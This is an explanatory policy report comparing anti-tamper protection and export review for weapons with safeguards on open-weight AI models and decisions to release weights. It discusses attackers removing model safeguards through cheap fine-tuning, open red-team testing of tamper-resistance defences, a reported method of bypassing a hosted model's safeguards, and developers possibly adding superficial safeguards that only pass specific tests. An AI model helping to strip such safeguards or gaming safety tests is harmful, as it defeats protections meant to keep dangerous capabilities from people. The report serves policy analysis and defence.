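| Steps the safeguard withstands | Time gained |
|---|---|
| 500 | 17 minutes |
| 10,000 | 5.6 hours |
| 3.9 million | 90 days |

A 90-day delay might give a software company time to fix a serious flaw, but 17 minutes is too short to prepare a response. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they doubt whether anyone yet knows how to make models resistant enough to matter.

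A longer delay would have to come from human work, such as finding a successful attack or collecting training material. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle collecting the material is, and that obstacle disappears once someone publishes the material or the finished model.

Delay is therefore most useful against accidents and casual misuse, where the person would not look for an altered model. It is much less useful against a small, skilled group that wants help with a weapon. Such a group needs to succeed only once and may never publish the result, so the defenders might not know that the protection had been broken.

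### Who checks the protection

A promise of delay is only as reliable as the tests that support it. Testing arrangements differ greatly among weapons, cryptographic devices and open-weight models.

| What is tested | Who tests it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-tamper protection on US weapons | Evaluators outside the weapon programme | The requirement for a test, but no results |
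| Cryptographic devices and software | Accredited independent laboratories | A certificate and a description of the security rules |
| Safeguards in open-weight models | Anyone with the weights and enough computing power | Whatever the testers choose to publish |

#### Secret tests of weapons

Under the Department of Defense directive, the evaluators check whether the protection meets both the programme's and the department's requirements. The Air Force writes the guidelines for these evaluations. The National Security Agency, which is responsible for American codes, also confirms that a weapon's encryption is as strong as the rest of its protection.

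The evaluators are independent of the programme office but not of the department. The department still has an incentive to find faults, because it would suffer if an enemy defeated the protection. An AI company has a weaker incentive to find faults in a safeguard, since other people may bear most of the harm when it fails.

Outsiders cannot tell how well the department's anti-tamper protection works. When GAO reviewed it in 2008, a team from several parts of the department was verifying anti-tamper techniques. One programme office had not consulted the team and assumed that meeting the National Security Agency's hundreds of requirements for protecting information systems would be enough. A programme official told GAO that the protection chosen for one of the programme's critical technologies might not prevent reverse engineering. The department had paid for a study of how effective the techniques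 generally were, but GAO's public report does not give the findings.

The directive also instructs policy officials to change international policy where appropriate after "tamper events", so the department evidently expects to detect some. It has not published how many it has found.

#### Public certificates for cryptographic devices

FIPS 140-3 is the US government standard for cryptographic modules, which are the chips, devices and programs that encrypt data and hold the keys. It applies to sensitive but unclassified information. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the certification scheme with the Canadian government.

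NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* describes the process by which a manufacturer gives its module and supporting documents to an accredited laboratory. The laboratory tests them using published methods meant to produce the same result in any laboratory. The scheme's staff review the findings and add successful modules to a public database. The detailed requirements are in an international standard that most readers have to buy, although NIST offers a limited number of free copies.

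The standard has four security levels, intended for places ranging from a guarded building to an unprotected location. A captured missile is at the unprotected end. For hardware, the lower levels put more emphasis on showing that someone has tampered with a device, while the highest requires the device to detect an intrusion and erase its secrets.

NIST describes these levels as qualitative. A Level 4 device meets stricter requirements than a Level 2 device, but unlike the TL-15 rating for safes, which specifies a time, the levels do not indicate how many months or dollars an attacker would need.

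In early December 2026, NIST listed 771 active certificates. One of them, issued in July, is for NVIDIA's H100, the graphics processor that can run encrypted AI models in a protected area. The certificate shows that the module met the standard's requirements for cryptography, but not that it is impossible to extract a model from the chip.

According to NIST's *Validated Modules*, a certificate indicates only that a module conforms to the standard. The scheme does not assess the supplier's reliability or ownership, or check the manufacturer's description of its product. A certificate covers a stated version, so a buyer has to check that the product on offer is the version the laboratory tested.

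US federal agencies nevertheless have a strong reason to use certified modules. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, NIST views uncertified cryptography as providing no protection. Few of the safeguards on open-weight models would count as protection under a similar rule.

Certification can also be slow. The scheme had a significant backlog in 2020, and the H100's certificate came about four years after NVIDIA announced the chip, although some of that time may have passed before the company applied. A similar scheme for AI models might finish evaluating a model after most users had moved on to a newer one.

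#### Open tests of models

Researchers can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission and publish what they find. Qi and colleagues did this and found that early claims for RepNoise and TAR were too strong. Shared benchmarks such as TamperBench make it easier to compare defences.

Casper and colleagues find that there is still no agreed way to test a model's resistance to tampering. Researchers measure the attacker's effort in steps, tokens, compute or human work, and no set of tests covers all the known ways of altering a model. Casper and colleagues warn that developers could exploit the lack of a standard by adding superficial safeguards that do well on a particular test.

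Testers also need many attempts to support a low probability of failure. If n independent attacks all fail, a common rule puts the highest plausible chance of success, with 95 percent confidence, at

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If 30 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10 percent. To claim a rate below 1 percent, a developer would need about 300 failed attacks. Model testers can run that many because they can restore the original file after each attempt. A weapon programme cannot use up 300 missiles in testing, so its evaluators have to rely more on judgement about the design.

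Even 300 failed attacks are no evidence of resistance to an attack that nobody tried. The Dallas chip's evaluators could have repeated their tests indefinitely without discovering Kuhn's approach.

### Whether to keep the techniques secret

Huber and Scott argue for secrecy because knowing how a protection works helps an opponent defeat it. Their argument is strongest when the enemy has captured only one missile, since a wrong approach may ruin the missile, and an enemy who doesn't know how the protection works is more likely to choose one. Announcing that American weapons are protected, without describing how, may also discourage some opponents from trying to defeat the protection.

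The opposing argument dates to 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about the system except the key. An army can replace a key in hours, but may need years to replace a whole design. Open designs also attract more people who might find a weakness before an enemy does.

Secrecy also causes problems for the weapon designers. In 2004 the Department of Defense kept its descriptions of anti-tamper techniques in a classified database, and GAO found that some programme managers were unsure which techniques they could use. Wider discussion might have helped some of them avoid the coatings that made their systems malfunction.

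The advantage of secrecy also shrinks each time engineers reuse a technique. Suppose an enemy needs three years to read the software in one missile and spends two of them working out how the protection works. If ten other weapons use the same technique, the enemy may need only about a year for each. Huber and Scott recommend looking for an existing technique before developing a new one, because reuse saves money. That is reasonable, but one success can then weaken the protection on several weapons, which is a milder version of the problem with published models.

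Keeping a safeguard's method secret does little to protect an open-weight model. Zloczower and colleagues used the same kinds of fine-tuning against six defences and did not need a special attack for each. Developers should therefore assume, as cryptographers do, that attackers know how the safeguard works.

A better argument for caution about publishing attacks is that developers cannot repair the copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often tell the manufacturer first, so that it can send out a fix before they publish. With a downloadable model, detailed instructions would help attackers with every existing copy, while developers could use the lesson only in their next release.

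Researchers can reduce this risk by reporting that a safeguard failed, what kind of attacker defeated it and what resources the attack took, without giving instructions for repeating the attack. The armed forces could similarly publish the share of weapons that fail their first independent evaluation, without naming a weapon or a technique. One reasonable objection is that a high figure might encourage an enemy to try harder. But without any figures, taxpayers and allied buyers have to take the promised delay on trust.

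## Deciding whether to release at all: export review and open-weight release

Anti-tamper protection matters only once someone else has the weapon or the model weights. A government can refuse to sell a weapon, and a developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers. The United States has an established procedure for deciding whether to export a weapon, while AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to release weights.

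### How officials review an arms sale

The United States provides military equipment and services to more than 100 foreign governments and international organisations. GAO's *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026) describes how officials decide what each may receive.

If a friendly government asked for Huber and Scott's jam-resistant missile, the request would go to the military department that owns the technology, such as the Air Force. A foreign disclosure officer there would check whether the United States had already agreed to share the same or similar technology with that country. If a policy or an earlier sale covered the request, the officer would forward it to DSCA for final approval. The check can take from a few days to a year, but officials estimated that delays at this point affect fewer than 10 percent of requests.

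If no existing policy covers the missile, the Air Force can refuse the request, adopt a new policy if it has the authority, or send the request to specialist reviewers. Separate groups review stealth, encryption, night vision, satellite navigation and missile technology, so a single fighter aircraft may need approval from several. The group that reviews stealth exports now also handles anti-tamper systems. Any group can block the sale, and no office has authority over the whole process, which Defense Department officials described to GAO as "hydra-headed".

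About 7,000 cases a year go through this review. One official estimated that more than 70 percent continue existing sales, for example by adding support or updates for equipment the buyer already has. On that estimate, the number needing a closer look is at most about

7,000 × 0.30 = 2,100 a year

A refusal is often not final. Officials told GAO that they try to find out why a request was refused, then change the request or the product. If only the encryption reviewers object, officials may look for a different communications device. Some export versions presumably begin this way. An AI developer can do something similar by releasing the weights of a weaker model than the one it sells access to.

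### Anti-tamper as a condition of export

Under DSCA's manual for arms sales, the sale of a weapon that contains critical program information needs written approval from the Defense Department's anti-tamper office at two points. The office must approve the protection plan before the US government makes a formal offer, and a programme without a plan must submit one at least 60 days before the intended offer. Testing must finish 60 days before the hardware ships, and the office must accept the results before shipment.

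DSCA uses standard wording to tell buyers that a weapon may contain anti-tamper protection, and that the protection will not affect operation or maintenance if they follow the technical documentation. The wording does not identify the protected parts. The buyer pays for any upkeep the protection needs.

In its 2004 audit, GAO found that a programme with a waiver planned to add anti-tamper techniques only if the government approved the system for export. This saves money if the system is never sold abroad, but American forces could still lose the unprotected weapon in battle.

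### Pressure for speed

Arms sales through this programme rose from just over $80 billion in fiscal year 2023 to about $118 billion in 2024, and the number of reviewers did not keep up. In a Defense Department survey of ten organisations involved in reviews, six said they had missed deadlines. The Navy estimated it was short of 126 full-time staff.

After Russia invaded Ukraine, some reviews that would normally have taken a year took weeks, and a few took hours. Officials told GAO that staff managed this by working a lot of overtime and putting other cases aside.

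In April 2025 President Trump ordered reforms to speed up arms sales. The Defense Department drew up 33 changes, started on them that November and had completed 26 by May 2026. They include common measures of how long reviews take and a senior board to oversee the changes. The department is also writing more policies in advance, so that officers can approve likely requests without starting a new review.

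In February 2026, DSCA's *Department of War Finalizes Realignment of the Defense Security Cooperation Agency* (2026) announced that DSCA and the agency responsible for technology security now both report to the under secretary who oversees weapons buying. The department expects this to bring security into weapons design earlier, which would help with the late and expensive changes that GAO found in 2004. But the announcement also makes that under secretary responsible for accelerating sales, so the same official now oversees the people who may have reasons to object to them.

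State Department officials warned GAO that faster reviews could be dangerous because it is hard to speed them up without making them less thorough. The anti-tamper conditions remain in the manual. If the rest of the review gets faster, those conditions are more likely to be what holds up a sale, and the officials who enforce them will probably come under more pressure.

### Control after delivery

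A seller can keep some control by stationing its own people with the equipment. One example is the programme that had US personnel keep its equipment in a locked room abroad while it waited for a protection technique. Officials told GAO in 2004 that such physical security can be less reliable than real anti-tamper protection. It prevents the unsupervised access that Anderson and Kuhn considered decisive, but only while the guards are there, which requires the host country's consent.

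The seller can also control what the equipment needs to keep working, such as spare parts, software updates and encryption keys. After the 1979 revolution, the United States stopped supplying parts for Iran's 79 F-14 fighters. Iran still kept some of them flying for more than four decades by stripping others, making its own parts and smuggling in more. The Pentagon eventually shredded many of its own retired F-14s so that their parts could not reach Iran. Cutting off supplies reduced the number of aircraft Iran could fly, but it didn't protect their secrets, because engineers can take apart a grounded aircraft as easily as a working one.

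#### The F-35 "kill switch"

In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing some intelligence with it. Politicians and commentators in Europe began to ask whether the United States could also disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to allies.

Joachim Schranzhofer, a spokesman for the German defence company Hensoldt, told the newspaper *Bild* that a kill switch in the F-35 was more than a rumour. He also said that the United States could ground the aircraft more easily through the mission-planning system. He gave no technical evidence for the kill switch, and Hensoldt makes radars for the Eurofighter, a competitor of the F-35.

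The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme said there was no kill switch. Belgium's chief of defence, Frederik Vansina, said there was no indication that one was possible and that the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft. Neither statement ruled out the slower kind of control, and Vansina acknowledged that the F-35 depends on a worldwide supply of parts.

It also depends on software updates and on files describing the radars it may meet, and American facilities do much of the work on both. An ally cut off from all this could probably still fly its aircraft at first, but over time more of them would be out of service and their information about enemy defences would become outdated. Portugal's defence minister at the time, Nuno Melo, cited possible limits on use, maintenance and components as a reason to hesitate over buying the F-35.

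In February 2026 a Dutch defence minister, Gijs Tuinman, said that an F-35 could be "jailbroken" like an iPhone, meaning that its owner could bypass its software restrictions. He did not explain how. There is no public evidence of a kill switch, but outsiders cannot inspect the software to rule one out. The United States has a good deal of influence over F-35 owners whether or not a kill switch exists.

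### Keeping the model on a server

A developer that hosts a model keeps much more control over it than the seller of a fighter jet keeps over the jet, because the developer's customers never receive the model. In June 2026 the US government used that control to withdraw two models almost everywhere at once.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably sort users by nationality, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

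The US government was worried about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. By 1 July the government had lifted the restrictions. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was to return gradually, while Mythos 5 was cleared for American organisations first.

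Whoever was right about the danger, the government's order could work only because the weights were on Anthropic's servers. If the company had published them, the same order would have left every downloaded copy working.

### Releasing in stages

Casper and colleagues describe several ways a developer can let people use a model before publishing it, including trials with a small group of users, and services that let customers fine-tune the model without receiving its weights. During such a trial, a developer may choose to leave harmful fine-tuning unblocked to see what people would do with the published model.

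OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in four sizes between February and November 2019. It published the smallest first and watched for misuse before publishing the next. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it released the largest version, with 1.5 billion weights. Staged release works best when the smaller versions share the largest one's problems, because watching them will not reveal a dangerous ability that only the largest has.

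Giving even a few people the weights carries more risk. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights where anyone could download them.

Developers can also put part of a model on the user's device and keep the rest on a server. The two parts have to exchange data for every new word, which makes the model slower. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct the server's part if it is small, and that nobody knows how large it would have to be to make reconstruction difficult.

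Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A developer could publish an encrypted model and keep the ability to prepare questions for it. In practice, existing systems can handle models with only tens of millions of weights, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has more than 100 billion. A developer could also tie encrypted weights to trusted hardware, but users would then lose much of what they want from an open model.

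These steps help only if the developer is willing to stop the release. A company that has already announced a date and promised customers the weights will find it harder to act on a bad result.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make the model. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned it to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, then tested the altered model. This test was more demanding than checking whether the released version refused harmful requests.

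They compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with leading open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. It did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold for danger in both subjects. It may have been slightly better at biology than the other open models, but not by enough to advance substantially on what people could already download. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish.

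One strength of the test is that few attackers have OpenAI's staff, computing power and experience, so the company's own attempt may well achieve more than most of them could. Another is that OpenAI asked outside experts, including METR, to review its methods.

One objection to the comparison with o3 is that people could use o3 only through OpenAI, which could watch for misuse and block customers, so an open model with the same abilities would be more dangerous. OpenAI can answer that o3 was below the danger threshold even without those controls, but the decision then depends on whether the threshold was in the right place. OpenAI chose the threshold and most of the tests, and it wanted to release the model.

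Comparing a model with others already available has a different weakness. Suppose each new open model is only 5 percent more capable than the best existing one, and developers consider that too small a difference to matter. After ten releases, the best open model would be

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

times as capable as the first, although no single release had seemed important. A fixed threshold avoids this problem.

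The result also reflects what OpenAI could do in 2025. Attackers may later have better training methods and better tools to connect to the model, and OpenAI can't withdraw the weights if a new test shows that the model is more dangerous. The test scores also don't measure how much the model would help a person carry out an attack, so the real danger could be smaller than the scores suggest, or larger if the tests missed something.

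### How US export law treats weights

Export controls have barely applied to dangerous model weights for most of the past two years. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs them, added the weights of certain advanced closed models to its list of controlled items. The control covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that published weights were exempt from the licence requirement. A company could therefore have needed a licence to send a model's weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them for anyone to download. The bureau also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since anyone could already download a better model.

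The exemption made some sense because a licence cannot control a file that is already public, but it did nothing to make developers think harder before publishing one.

The rule never came into practical use. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the bureau announced that it would not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally withdrew the rule 18 months later, taking effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the changes included removing the category for model weights.

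As of early December 2026, the US control list has no category specifically for weights. The government still has more general powers. The Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it a private letter, as it did to Anthropic in June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions the legal basis of the Anthropic letter, which cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries but applied to foreign nationals everywhere.

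The letter also depended on treating the use of a hosted model as an export. The Commerce Department had long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export if they could not download it, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The November rule narrowed the old position for data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies from China and some other countries, but did not settle whether an answer from a hosted model is an export.

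Weights fit export law more easily because they are the technology itself, as Rozenshtein notes. But the regulations have a general exception for published software, which probably covers weights that anyone can download. No one has tested whether the government could use a letter to stop a company from publishing weights. A court deciding this would have to consider freedom of speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should include protections for speech, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

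American law also has little power over a Chinese company that publishes a model from China. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still help if they apply at the right points. One possible point is the supply of advanced chips, which the November rule restricts. Restricting chips may slow the training of future models, but it does not affect weights that people already have.

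The government has been no stricter with American open models. In August 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that they were exempt from the government's new voluntary safety review of advanced models. If that is correct, open models may get less official attention before release than hosted ones, even though a developer can switch off a hosted model and nobody can recall an open one.

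### The case for publishing weights

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter in 2026 warning the US government against broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare. The companies have commercial reasons to oppose such restrictions, but some of the arguments for open models are strong.

One benefit of releasing weights is research. Casper and colleagues, who take the dangers seriously, point out that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the best available. Qi and colleagues could test the RepNoise and TAR defenses thoroughly because they had the protected weights.

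Open models also help people who cannot build their own. Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never have the money to train an advanced model, and that many cannot afford to depend on closed ones. They can adapt an open model to a local language or legal system. If American companies stopped publishing weights, many of these users would probably choose Chinese models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) adds that a mixture of open and closed models helps spread tools for defending against attacks.

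A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can keep patients' records to itself and avoid depending on a supplier that might raise prices or stop the service. Anthropic's customers lost access to two models in one evening because of a letter to the company. People who had downloaded an open model would still have had it. Supporters of open release see this dispersal of power as one of its main benefits.

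Only some of these benefits require publishing the weights for everyone. A developer could give selected researchers access to a model's internals, or supply weights to a hospital under contract, although weights shared this way can easily leak, as LLaMA's did. Independence from the developer is harder to provide without publishing the weights, because the power to withdraw a dangerous model also lets the developer withdraw a useful one.

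### The case for holding some back

Few people who worry about open weights want to ban them altogether. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, look for options between fully open and fully closed models, because developers cannot recall published weights and users can bypass their safeguards. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, published by Tech Policy Press, opposes a ban but argues that open models should face the same requirements to reduce risk as closed ones.

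Some heads of AI companies also want limits. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that governments should have the power to block a model if outside assessment found that it posed unacceptable risks. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it could benefit from restrictions on open ones. Mark Zuckerberg has a less obvious interest in such restrictions, because Meta built much of its reputation in AI on open models. Yet in July 2025 he wrote that, as AI became much more capable, Meta would have to be careful about what it published.

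The main argument for caution is that withholding a safe model is easier to correct than releasing a dangerous one. A developer that holds back a model that turns out to be safe can publish the weights a year later, losing a year of benefits, but it cannot recall the copies of a published model that turns out to help people make biological weapons. This argument is strongest for abilities that could be used to kill many people and weakest for ordinary ones, where a year's delay may do more harm than the misuse it prevents.

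Opponents reply that developers and governments may exaggerate the danger to protect a business or gain power. Independent testing would help check their claims, as it does for weapons. Opponents also point out that one company's restraint achieves little if another publishes an equally capable model, so the capability gap between open and closed models matters.

In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best closed ones. More precise figures tend to be old. Casper and colleagues cite an estimate of 6 to 12 months from research published in 2024 and 2025. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, put the performance gap at about 15 percent at an earlier date. The gap also depends on the task, and the leading companies have stronger models they have not released at all.

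If open models keep trailing closed ones by this much, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model will appear in a downloadable one some months later, unless the developers of open models agree to leave it out. Software companies could use those months to find and repair flaws with the closed model's help. Public health agencies would need much longer to prepare for a new biological threat.
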